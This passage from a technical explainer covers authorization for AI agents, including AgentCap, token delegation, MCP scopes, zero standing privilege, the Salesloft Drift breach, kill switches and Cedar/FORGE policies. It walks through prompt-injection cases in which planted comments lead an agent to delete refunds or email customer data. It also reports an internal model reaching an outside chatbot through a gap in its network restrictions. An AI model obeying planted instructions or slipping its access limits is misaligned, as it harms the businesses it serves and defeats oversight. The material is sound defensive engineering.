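6. The agent already holds valid permissions for any prerequisite steps.
7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination with others held in the same session.

If all seven hold, the engine signs a token for one agent, session, action, resource and intent, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A separate gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token hasn't expired or been revoked, that it has calls remaining, and that the right agent is presenting it for the right action. The tool runs only if these checks pass. In the paper's banking policy, permission to send money lasts thirty seconds, covers one payment and requires permission to read the account balance first.

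The declared intent offers little protection by itself, because the model supplies it and a hijacked agent can declare any intent the policy allows. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge this and use the intent only to tie a token to one approved purpose. The check on the source of arguments gives much more protection. The policy marks the user's request and certain database fields as trusted, and free text from documents and tools as untrusted. AgentCap records where values came from and blocks a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. It still allows a payment to a recipient the user named, even if an untrusted document also mentions that recipient.

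This works well when a planted instruction contains a stranger's account number, but it would protect Dana less. She typed no refund numbers, so the agent can delete refunds only if the policy treats the table's number column as trusted. If a planted comment contains an instruction to delete refund 4417, the policy allows the deletion because that number is also in the trusted column.

An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, the minimum for sending money in the banking policy. Each refused or suspicious call multiplies the score by 0.7, while each normal call closes only 1% of the gap to 1. One refusal lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal calls to get back to 0.8. An honest mistake, such as trying to pay before checking the balance, could block payments for a long time.

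Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo with 949 attacked tasks and InjecAgent with 1,054. The arrows in this table run from the unprotected agent to the agent with AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Loss in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
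| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

AgentCap also did better than Progent, an earlier design in which the model writes a policy for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent completed only 59.6% of tasks under attack, often because its policies blocked legitimate arguments that the model had not anticipated. AgentCap's checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds.

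These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote each policy by hand after seeing descriptions of the tools and the user tasks, whereas a retailer would have to write its policy before knowing what Dana will ask. The comparison is still fair, because the researchers froze the policies before the tests and included no rules against particular attacks. The attacks came from the benchmarks, so nobody had designed them to get around AgentCap. Each condition ran only once. Some attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments that the policy had not marked as sensitive, or text from fields that nobody had labelled. Others only made the agent write something false in its reply, which no check on tool calls can catch.

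### How a second agent escapes the original limits

Suppose Dana's agent asks a reporting agent to total October's refunds by store. Dana's agent has a token that allows reading and deleting, but the reporting agent only needs to read. The easiest approach is to pass on the token unchanged, which lets the reporting agent delete too. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none restricts delegated authority by default. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspected the code of the other two. None of the three is presented as an authorization system, so developers have to add these limits themselves.

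Token exchange gives the reporting agent its own token, with Dana as the subject, the reporting agent as the actor and Dana's agent nested inside as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, earlier actors are informational only, and the receiving service must ignore them when it decides on access. The standard also doesn't require the new token's scopes to be a subset of the old token's.

The original limits can disappear here. Suppose a planted comment leads the reporting agent to request a token for the email service. Let *A*<sub>2</sub> be what the retailer has approved the reporting agent to do, and *T*<sub>2</sub> what its part of the job needs. Its effective rights should be

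*E*<sub>2</sub> = *E* ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub> ∩ *T*<sub>2</sub>,

which can never exceed *E*. The authorization server may check only *U* ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub> instead. Dana may send email and so may the reporting agent, so the server issues the token, although *E* never included email. Dana's word "October" can get lost even earlier. The scope "refunds:read" has no room for a month, so the reporting agent learns of that limit only if the first agent happens to repeat it.

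AgentCap prevents the escape to email. A child token is valid only if it has the same action and resource as its parent, allows no more calls, expires no later, and permits fewer further handovers. The gateway checks every link in the chain back to the original token. In controlled tests, it rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. But because the resource must stay the same, Dana's agent can't narrow a permission for North refunds to one store when it delegates, and can only give the helper less time and fewer calls.

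Dantuluri and Sundi propose a broker that issues a new token at each handover, limited to the receiving agent's task and bound to its workload identity. They simulated 2,000 delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper could reach all 8,100 with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. This difference mostly follows from the set-up, since the shared token allowed everything and the broker's tokens allowed only the helper's job. (Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.) In a more informative test, a stolen token worked whenever the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, so the broker is only as secure as the authentication it relies on.

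### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Dana's agent would probably reach the refund service through a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol. The July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Remote servers that support it should use OAuth 2.1, while a server on the user's own machine gets credentials, such as a stored key, from its environment.

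Where authorization applies, the agent's software must name the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the tool server to pass the agent's token on to the retailer's database. To call the database, the tool server must use a separate token issued for it. A malicious tool server therefore can't use the token from Dana's agent at another server that follows these rules. The revision also discourages the open registration that produced anonymous clients, and keeps it only for compatibility with older systems.

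The rules on scopes are looser. Agents should request only the scopes they need. If Dana's agent tries to delete a refund with a token that only permits reading, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The agent's software then requests a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before. This avoids repeated interruptions, but the agent accumulates permissions as it works and the procedure provides no way to give them back. After reading refunds, looking up a customer and emailing a store manager, the agent could hold all three permissions at once, the combination an attacker needs to send customer data out of the company. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents keeping earlier scopes as a way to support long tasks that need more permissions as they progress.

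Tabata also explains that the revision clarifies established OAuth practice and adds no fundamentally new concepts. Several problems therefore remain open. The protocol does not specify how a tool server should obtain Dana's authority over the database behind it, and South notes that developers often build their own solutions. Dantuluri and Sundi point out that the protocol neither requires authority to shrink from one agent to the next nor records the chain of agents. It has no standard way to check where an argument came from. A retailer that follows every rule in the specification can still let the reporting agent send email.

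### Consumer agents that log in as their users

Millions of people may soon have to answer the same questions without an IT department. In December 2026, OpenAI made its personal agents, called Dots, available to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access.

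Dots can also log in to ordinary websites with the user's saved passwords. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over* describes how the password manager 1Password asks the user to approve a login and then fills in the password itself, so the model never sees it. The agent still gets access to the account. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves only the login, and the agent then stays signed in until the session expires.

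When an agent uses a person's login session, it is impersonating that person to the website. An ordinary login session has no scopes and no field that names the agent. South warns that agents which operate a browser bypass the authorization controls built into APIs. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests having the agent notice that a television you recently bought has become cheaper and, once you approve, request a refund of the difference. At many shops, the same session would also let the agent cancel an order or change the delivery address.

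Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Wallet feature makes the user approve each purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The shop then receives a payment token instead of the card details. This is much closer to a capability than a login is, because the user authorizes one purchase and the agent never holds the card number. Card networks already had a way to issue such tokens, but most websites have nothing similar for changing an address.

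## Zero standing privilege: access that exists only during a task

The token that Dana's agent received in the exchange expires at 10:05, but Dana's own right to delete North refunds does not. She might use that right on three days a month, but anyone who takes over her session can use it at any time. Permission that stays in force whether or not its holder is using it is called standing privilege. Under zero standing privilege, nobody holds privileged access until a task needs it, and whoever receives it loses it when the task ends.

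Delinea's *Zero Standing Privilege (ZSP)* credits the term to the research firm Gartner. Gartner's *Remove Standing Privileges Through a Just-in-Time PAM Approach*, by Felix Gaehtgens, Abhyuday Data and Michael Kelley, set out the idea in September 2019. PAM is privileged access management, the control of accounts that can change or destroy important systems. Many PAM products kept the passwords of these accounts in a vault, lent them out on request and changed them after use. Virkkula's *Gartner: standing privileges in IT are a risk* (2019) quotes Gartner's objection that the account and its privileges still exist even when a PAM tool controls the account.

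Gartner's remedy was just-in-time (JIT) access, which grants a permission on request for a limited time. Remediant (2019) quotes the report's description of zero standing privilege as "the purest form of JIT". Delinea, Remediant and Virkkula's employer, SSH, all sell PAM software, and Remediant and SSH were advertising that the report mentioned them. Gartner returned to the subject in October 2023. The summary by ARCON, another vendor, is slightly more modest, urging companies to implement just-in-time privileges and to "pursue" zero standing ones.

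### A short token is not a short permission

People easily confuse zero standing privilege with short-lived tokens or with narrow permissions. A company can have any one of these without the other two:

| What the retailer limits | Example | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The life of the credential | The agent gets a new token every five minutes, for a role that can always delete any refund | Steal whatever renews the token, and delete any refund at any hour |
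| The life of the permission | The agent joins that role for 15 minutes when a task needs it | Delete any refund during those 15 minutes |
| The scope of the permission | The agent can always delete refunds, but only in North | Delete North refunds at any hour |

An agent that gets a new token for a permanently privileged role still has standing privilege. If its software can replace each expired token without anyone making a new decision, the access effectively never ends. For example, in a common OAuth arrangement, the server issues a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens without involving the user again.

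Vendors disagree about what must be removed between tasks. *The Case for Zero Standing Privileges*, by the identity company Okta, describes a feature that grants Okta's most powerful administrator roles just in time. Flaster (2024), in *Zero Standing Privileges (ZSP)*, would reserve the term for systems that create a permission when someone needs it and delete it afterwards. Temporary entry to an existing role would not count, because the role stays in the company's directory and an attacker who gains the power to edit permissions can use it without approval.

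Flaster was writing for CyberArk, a PAM vendor that has an interest in a strict definition. His example is also weaker than it looks, because an attacker who can edit permissions can usually create a new role as easily as join an old one. Deleting the role after 15 minutes probably helps more against neglect, because over a few years a permanent role tends to accumulate members and permissions that nobody remembers adding.

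### One grant from request to record

A just-in-time grant has the same eight steps whoever receives it. The table shows these steps for three recipients at the retailer: an administrator who has to repair the orders database, a deployment pipeline (software that automatically installs new versions of a program) that has to update the website, and Dana's agent, which has to clean up the duplicates.

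| Step | Administrator | Deployment pipeline | Dana's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | She asks for write access to the orders database for an hour | The pipeline requests access to the web servers when a release starts | The agent's software requests permission to delete a refund |
| Evidence | An open fault ticket, her place on the duty rota, a second factor | The pipeline's workload identity, a reviewed code change, passed tests | The agent's identity, Dana's session and her request, the proposed call |
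| Decision | A colleague approves | A rule approves | A rule approves, perhaps after Dana confirms |
| Creation | The system creates a role for this one database and adds her to it | The cloud platform issues credentials for these servers only | The authorization server issues a permission for that refund |
| Use | She types commands and reads the results | The pipeline runs a fixed script | The agent deletes the refund, then chooses its next step |
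| Expiry | After an hour | After ten minutes | After one minute or one deletion |
| Removal | The system deletes the role and closes her connections | The system deletes the credentials when the release ends, even if it fails | The system deletes the permission when the task ends |
| Record | Ticket, approver, commands | Code version, tests, servers changed | Dana's words, the agent's run, each refund it deleted |

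In each case the requester starts with an identity but no permissions, and a component outside the requester decides whether to grant access. But an agent needs a credential even to prove its identity, a problem that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls the bootstrap paradox. The paper proposes giving the agent a lasting credential that proves only which software is running, and issuing the authority to act separately, after checking the user, the policy and the proposed call. If the lasting credential also let the agent delete refunds, it would be a standing privilege.

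Expiry and removal are separate steps, and one can fail without the other. Suppose the retailer adds the administrator to a role and relies on a nightly job to remove her. If the job crashes, her temporary access becomes permanent and probably nobody notices. It is safer to write the end time into the permission itself, so that the enforcement point refuses it after that time even if the clean-up never runs. The retailer also needs to close her connections, because a database that checks her credentials only when she connects will let her keep working in the same session all afternoon.

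The three cases differ most in how much anyone knows at the start about the access needed. The pipeline's script lists what it needs. The administrator knows roughly what she has to repair, and conventional PAM tools give her a session of about an hour in which she can do anything her role allows. Dana's agent finds out what it needs as it works, so it will make several requests, and each can be much smaller. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) goes furthest in narrowing access. Its agent has no standing write credentials, and the system ties each credential to a signed description of one action, for a single transaction. A person would find it maddening to make a request for every deletion, but this is practical for software.

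Agents are poor judges of what to request, though. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when one with fewer privileges would have been enough. The retailer could instead have a separate program work out the permissions from Dana's request before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested this on tasks at a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, weighted from 1 to 3 by how dangerous they were. A small language model learned from 500 labelled tasks which permissions each task needed, then predicted the permissions for 100 new tasks.

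Compared with granting everything, limiting each department to its role removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions. Adding the model's prediction raised this to 84.4%, but that figure includes permissions the system was wrong to remove, and 21% of tasks lost at least one they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but it gave 42% of tasks at least one they didn't need, compared with 23% for the small model. The paper's preset standard for real use required a precision of at least 0.90 and fewer than 10% of tasks missing a needed permission. No setting of either model met it. At these rates, between one in nine and one in five tasks would stall or need a further grant.

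The permissions in that test were also coarse, such as "read the database". A grant for Dana's task should be narrower, but the retailer may have trouble specifying it. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, there is no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing the purpose a person has approved in a form that the receiving service can enforce. For example, a token has a standard field for its expiry time, but not for a purpose such as removing October's duplicates.

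### How much exposure does a time limit remove?

One way to measure standing privilege is in permission-hours, the number of permissions multiplied by the hours that each is in force. Suppose an agent at the retailer holds forty permissions all year:

40 × 24 × 365 = 350,400 permission-hours.

Now suppose it holds nothing between tasks, and receives five permissions for 15 minutes on 200 occasions:

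5 × 0.25 × 200 = 250 permission-hours.

That is about 1,400 times less. Holding five permissions instead of forty accounts for a factor of 8, and the time limit accounts for a factor of 175. The agent now has some access for 50 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a thief who steals its credential at a random moment has roughly a 0.6% chance of finding any permission active.

Attacks on agents often happen during a task, when the agent has its permissions, rather than at random moments. For example, a planted comment in the refund table takes effect when the agent reads it. The factor of 175 gives almost no protection against this attack, and only the factor of eight helps. An honest misreading of "duplicates" also happens during the task.

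Fifteen minutes is also a long time for software. At two actions a second, an agent can take 1,800 actions in one window. If North had 1,500 refunds in October, the agent could delete all of them in twelve and a half minutes, before the permission expired. A clerk might delete thirty in the same window. Windows of this length came from human administration, where time is a fair proxy for how much someone can do. For agents it makes more sense to limit the number of actions as well, as AgentCap does when it allows one payment in thirty seconds.

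Permission-hours also treat every permission as equally dangerous, so an hour of reading store addresses counts as much as an hour of deleting refunds. The retailer could multiply each permission by a risk weight, as the classifier test did, but this would not change how many refunds an agent could delete in an access window.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves used valid tokens to copy data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, whose software stores customer records. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift's owner, Salesloft, hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. According to the findings in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attack went as follows:

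1. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it kept its code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and used personal access tokens, which are passwords for programs, to look for stored secrets.
2. They entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.
3. From August 8 to August 18, they used these tokens to export data from the customers' Salesforce accounts.

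The attackers then searched the exported data for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and passwords, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an account from Google and Mandiant (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They also deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, though the logs survived. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

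The attackers had tokens that Salesforce accepted as Drift's, so they did not need a flaw in its core platform. Shorter token lifetimes alone would not have stopped them. They had also stolen refresh tokens, The Hacker News reports, so they could have replaced each access token when it expired. This is an example of the first row of the earlier table, where the credential is short-lived but the permission never ends.

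Temporary credentials could have helped protect both Salesloft and its customers. The secrets in Salesloft's code and settings were useful because they still worked when the attackers found them. If its programs had received credentials only when they ran, and only for minutes, most of what the attackers collected would already have expired. The same goes for the keys they found in customers' data. Larsen and colleagues advise companies to search for the letters AKIA, which mark long-term Amazon keys. Cloudflare, one of the victims, doesn't ask customers for secrets but admits that they sometimes paste keys into support cases. Any key that expired an hour later would have been useless to the attackers by August.

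It is less clear how much zero standing privilege would have helped in the middle of the attack. A website's chat agent works around the clock, so there is no long idle period in which to remove its access. Salesforce could have granted access for one conversation and one customer's records at a time, which would have ruled out a bulk export. A time limit alone would have done little. Salesforce Ben reports that, after several days of studying the system, the attackers copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, well within a 15-minute window. Attackers who control Drift's own servers may also be able to request new permissions as Drift does. Salesloft later told customers to treat any Drift connection from outside its published list of network addresses as suspect. If Salesforce had checked that list before accepting each request, the tokens would have been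 of little use from the attackers' own machines.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Cloudflare learned on August 23 that it was affected, three days after the tokens had stopped working and six days after the export. An agent's access needs to be quicker to end than that. Expiry sets the latest time access can end, and revocation ends it earlier, for example when Dana sees the agent deleting refunds she recognises.

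Revoking a permission takes one command, but every service that accepts the token has to receive the revocation. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. If the service instead contacts the issuer on every call, it rejects the token as soon as it is revoked, but each call takes longer and calls fail when the issuer is down. A common compromise is to cache the issuer's answer briefly.

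OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that makes a compromise of this kind. Introduced in November 2026, it stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an ID, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. The delay comes from storing the answers to these checks, which OpenAI needs to do because of the volume of requests. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. It put the check where the model runs because researchers keep changing the code of their own jobs. If Control Room fails, every request fails.

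The delay matters because of how much an agent can do in the meantime. At the earlier rate of two actions a second:

| Time until the agent stops | Further actions |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds, OpenAI's maximum | 70 |
| 5 minutes, if the retailer waits for a short token to expire | 600 |
| 15 minutes, a full window | 1,800 |
| 2.5 hours | 18,000 |

The last row comes from a real delay. In September 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, an internal OpenAI model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The number of actions the agent can still take is

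*N* = *r* × (*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub>),

where *r* is its rate of action. OpenAI's 35 seconds cover only the last term. In September the first was apparently short, and the trouble lay in the other two. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments in which its models use tools, which shortens the first term but still leaves someone to decide.

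Control Room also stops the model but leaves its permissions in place. If Dana's agent has already started a script that deletes refunds one by one, the script will keep running without the model. Revoking the delete permission at the refund service stops the script, but leaves the agent free to try something else. The retailer should therefore be able to both stop the model and revoke its permissions.

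How quickly the retailer must revoke access depends on how much harm the agent can do with one more action. Seventy wrong deletions are a nuisance if the retailer has last night's backup. But even one email with the customer file attached is unacceptable, and no revocation is quick enough to prevent it, so the retailer has to check that action before it happens. Stopping the agent halfway can also do damage. If the agent merges two refund records by deleting both and then writing a corrected one, revoking its access after the second deletion loses the refund. Databases can avoid this by treating such steps as a single transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all.

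### How far companies have got

In its 2019 report, Gartner forecast that zero standing privilege through just-in-time access would cover 40% of privileged activity by 2022, up from 10% at the time. Virkkula and Centrify (2020), another PAM vendor, quoted the forecast to potential customers.

CyberArk (2026) reports that only 1% of organisations have fully implemented a modern just-in-time model, and that 91% say at least half of their privileged access is always on. The polling company Censuswide surveyed 500 US practitioners in November 2025 for CyberArk, which sells products meant to fix this problem. "Fully implemented" is also a demanding standard, because an organisation fails to meet it if one old server still has a permanent administrator.

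The survey doesn't strictly refute the forecast, because Gartner was counting activity and CyberArk was counting organisations. A company with 100 privileged accounts might convert the 40 that people use every day to just-in-time access and leave 60 old ones switched on and mostly idle. More than half of its access would always be on, yet nearly all of its activity would go through temporary grants. Both figures could be right if many companies were like this. But the idle accounts are the ones Gartner wanted to get rid of, so the survey result is still bad by Gartner's standard.

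Other answers in CyberArk's survey suggest why progress has been slow. Among respondents, 66% said that reviews of privileged access delay projects, and 63% admitted that employees bypass controls to move faster. The survey also found that 45% apply the same privileged access controls to AI agents as to people, which could mean giving an hour-long session to an agent that takes two actions a second.

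### What remains at "zero"

*Zero Standing Privileges* (Kirkwood, 2024), also written for CyberArk, describes the goal as a state in which no one has any entitlements until a request for them is approved. Even a company that does this for every person and agent still has some privilege in force at all times.

The service that creates the permissions is the most obvious example. It must be able to grant any of the agent's forty permissions at any hour, so all 350,400 permission-hours from the earlier calculation still exist, concentrated in one place. This is usually safer, because a company can guard one small service far better than forty permissions scattered over many accounts. But an attacker who takes over that service can create whatever access they want, and the record will look normal.

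Some emergency accounts also keep permanent privileges. Flaster points out that many companies used these "break-glass" accounts to recover after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines in July 2024. If the service that grants temporary access had crashed too, nobody could have requested access to repair it. Cloud platforms also have master accounts that customers can't delete, such as the root account at Amazon Web Services. Kirkwood accepts that zero standing privilege may not suit the top-level account a company uses to set up a new online service.

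Companies may also leave some permissions standing on purpose. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine tasks where little is at stake and mistakes are easy to reverse, and just-in-time access where the stakes are high. This is sensible, since making an agent request access to a store's opening hours protects nothing. Some read access should still be just-in-time, even though reading changes nothing, because a leak can't be reversed and the Drift attackers did most of their damage by reading.

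Finally, the agent's right to request access never expires. Suppose the retailer's rule approves every request from Dana's agent. A thief who has the agent's lasting identity can then get permission to delete refunds at any hour by asking for it. The retailer would still count 250 permission-hours a year instead of 350,400, but that reduction would barely hinder the thief. Temporary access protects against this only if approval depends on something the thief can't supply with the request, such as Dana's own confirmation or a ticket that somebody else opened.

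## Policies that decide from evidence at the time of the request

An open ticket protects the retailer's refunds only if the decision point checks the ticket when the agent asks to delete a refund. A dynamic policy is a rule whose result depends on evidence checked at the time of the request. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide to securing networks without trusting anyone just because they are inside, includes dynamic policy among its seven tenets. The evidence can include who is asking, the state of their device, the time and any reports of attacks in progress.

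The guide divides the decision point in two. A policy engine makes the decision, and a policy administrator carries it out by opening or closing the connection and issuing any credential. If the engine uses attributes in the way that Ferraiolo and colleagues describe, it handles a tool call roughly like this:

1. **Intercept.** The enforcement point holds the call before it reaches the refund service.
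2. **Gather.** The system collects attributes of Dana, her agent, the refund, the operation and the surroundings, such as the ticket and the clock.
3. **Evaluate.** The policy engine compares these attributes with its rules.
4. **Deny by default.** If no rule allows the call, the answer is no.
5. **Enforce.** The enforcement point releases the call or blocks it.
6. **Log.** The engine records the decision and the evidence behind it.

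NIST wrote its guide with people and devices in mind. The guide has systems grant access one session at a time, and it allows them to have evaluated the requester "sometime recently" rather than at the time of the request. It compares the area beyond a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone is trusted because they have passed security. An agent could do a lot of damage in that area, so it needs complete mediation, which means a check on every call. Commercial products now do this. Amazon Web Services' *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request.

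### A policy for Dana's agent

AgentCore's rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. The retailer could write this Cedar policy for deleting refunds:

```
permit (
  principal is Agent,
  action == Action::"DeleteRefund",
  resource is Refund
)
when {
  principal.user.region == resource.region &&
  context.ticket.status == "open" &&
  context.now.toTime() >= duration("8h") &&
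  context.now.toTime() < duration("18h")
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"DeleteRefund",
  resource is Refund
)
when { resource.classification == "restricted" };
```

| Part of the policy | What it means |
|---|---|
| `permit (...)` | This rule can allow an agent to delete a refund. It covers no other action. |
| `principal.user.region == resource.region` | The person the agent works for must belong to the refund's region. |
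| `context.ticket.status == "open"` | The clean-up ticket must be open now. |
| The two `toTime` lines | The time must be between 08:00 and 18:00, on Cedar's clock, which runs on UTC. |
| `forbid (...)` | This rule can only refuse, and it applies to every principal, including Dana. |
| `resource.classification == "restricted"` | Nobody may delete a refund with this label, which the fraud team puts on refunds under investigation. |

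Suppose the agent makes three requests on the same afternoon, all for refunds in North:

| Request | Ticket | Classification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10, delete refund 4417 | Open | Internal | Allowed. The permit rule matches and the forbid rule does not. |
| 14:15, delete refund 4502 | Open | Restricted | Refused. Both rules match, and in Cedar a forbid always wins. |
| 14:25, delete refund 4418 | Closed at 14:20 | Internal | Refused. No permit rule matches. |

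The log should distinguish the two refusals because they call for different responses. Somebody can reopen the ticket, but no additional permission will override the forbid rule.

When a rule causes an error, Cedar skips that rule and evaluates the others. If refund 4502 had no classification, the forbid rule would cause an error, Cedar would skip it, and the permit rule would allow the deletion. The retailer can prevent this by making the permit rule require a classification too, since an error in a permit rule leads to a refusal.

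Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, is a common alternative to Cedar. A Rego policy can iterate over large collections of data and fetch facts over the network while it runs. Cedar has no loops or outside calls, so it is less flexible, but every evaluation is guaranteed to finish and the rules are much easier to analyse.

### Who could falsify the evidence?

A policy is only as reliable as the facts it uses. It helps to ask who would have to lie, or make a mistake, for each fact to be wrong:

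| Evidence | At the retailer | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from an independent system | The ticket's status, the refund's region, Dana's region in a signed token | Someone who controls that system |
| Facts supplied in the request | The refund number, an amount, an order date | The agent, or anyone who can influence it |
| The agent's statement of purpose | "I am removing a duplicate" | The agent, and there is no record to compare it with |

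AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes the top two rows with an example. A customer's tier comes from a signed token, so the model cannot invent it. The order quantity comes from the model, and the policy limits it to acceptable values.

This works for a quantity because the tool acts on the same number that the policy checks. If an agent enters $400 for a $900 refund, the tool refunds only $400. A limit does little when the argument only states a fact, such as a date. Another of AWS's examples forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it reads that date from the tool's input. A model that supplied a more recent date would pass the check, unless the refund tool compared it with the real order. The decision point should look up such facts itself.

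Evidence can also move down the table when an agent gains new permissions. If Dana's agent can open tickets, the ticket's status is no longer independent evidence. An attacker could plant a comment with instructions for the agent to open a ticket before it starts deleting.

Systems that authorize by "intent" depend on the bottom row. They can't observe a model's purpose directly, so they ask the agent to declare it, as AgentCap does. A hijacked agent can declare a false purpose. An agent that mistakes the second jacket refund for a duplicate is just as hard to catch, because it will declare that it is removing a duplicate when it deletes the refund.

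AgentCap replies that a declaration can narrow access even though it can't justify it. If an agent declares "read refunds for a report" and then tries to delete a refund, the enforcement point can refuse because the request contradicts the declaration. The declaration also shows an auditor what the agent claimed to be doing. This defence is fair as long as a false declaration never gets the agent access that would be refused on the other evidence. A system could instead take the purpose from Dana's own words, which an attacker can't easily alter, but software would then have to interpret them.

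### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones, so it can't stop a leak that combines two permitted actions, such as reading the customer file and then emailing a stranger. The retailer could forbid all email outside the company, but then the agent couldn't email suppliers.

Dogwood, a language that AWS released in August 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on an agent's past tool calls. Its main operators, described in InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), can test whether something happened within a period, count how often it happened, or add up a running total. The retailer could use them to limit an agent to fifty deletions a day, or to stop it from emailing outsiders after it has read customer records.

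Agents often make several calls at once, so a small difference in a policy's wording can change what it allows. In AWS's example, a policy caps total transfers at $5,000, and three transfers of $2,000 arrive together. If the policy adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three because none has completed yet, whereas if it adds up requested transfers, it refuses the third.

The total also depends on when the history begins. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that the product keeps events for at most 24 hours within a session, and that a new session starts with an empty history. The retailer must therefore prevent the agent from starting a new session itself. Otherwise, the agent could delete fifty refunds, start a new session and delete fifty more.

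### FORGE: tracing what influenced an action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that records events in a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a node, and arrows run from each event to any others that may depend on it. The monitor uses a graph because a chronological list doesn't always show what influenced an action, especially when several agents work at once.

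FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a logic language from database research. This rule blocks leaks of the kind that threatens Dana's retailer:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule denies action *a* if *a* sends something outside, is "tainted" (influenced by untrusted text), and may contain sensitive data. Two further rules define an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The second of these refers to itself, so the label spreads along chains of any length. "HasSecret", the label for sensitive data, is defined the same way.

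When an agent attempts an action, FORGE finds the message that prompted it and waits until the graph contains everything that led up to that message. It then runs the rules on the graph, together with facts about the action and the authenticated user. A denial overrides any permission, and the agent receives an explanation that it can use to try again. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the default set by the operator.

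Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no action the policy denies will take place, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it has an effect and the recorded facts are accurate. The first assumption fails if code opens its own network connection in a way FORGE doesn't cover. Even when both assumptions hold, the policy itself may be wrong.

In a small test with five trials, an agent that had only a written instruction against leaking data leaked top-secret files every time. With FORGE it never did, and it still completed every harmless task. A larger test used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which AgentCap also ran, with GPT-4o as the agent. Every configuration in this table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence in its own right:

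| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model preselects the tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

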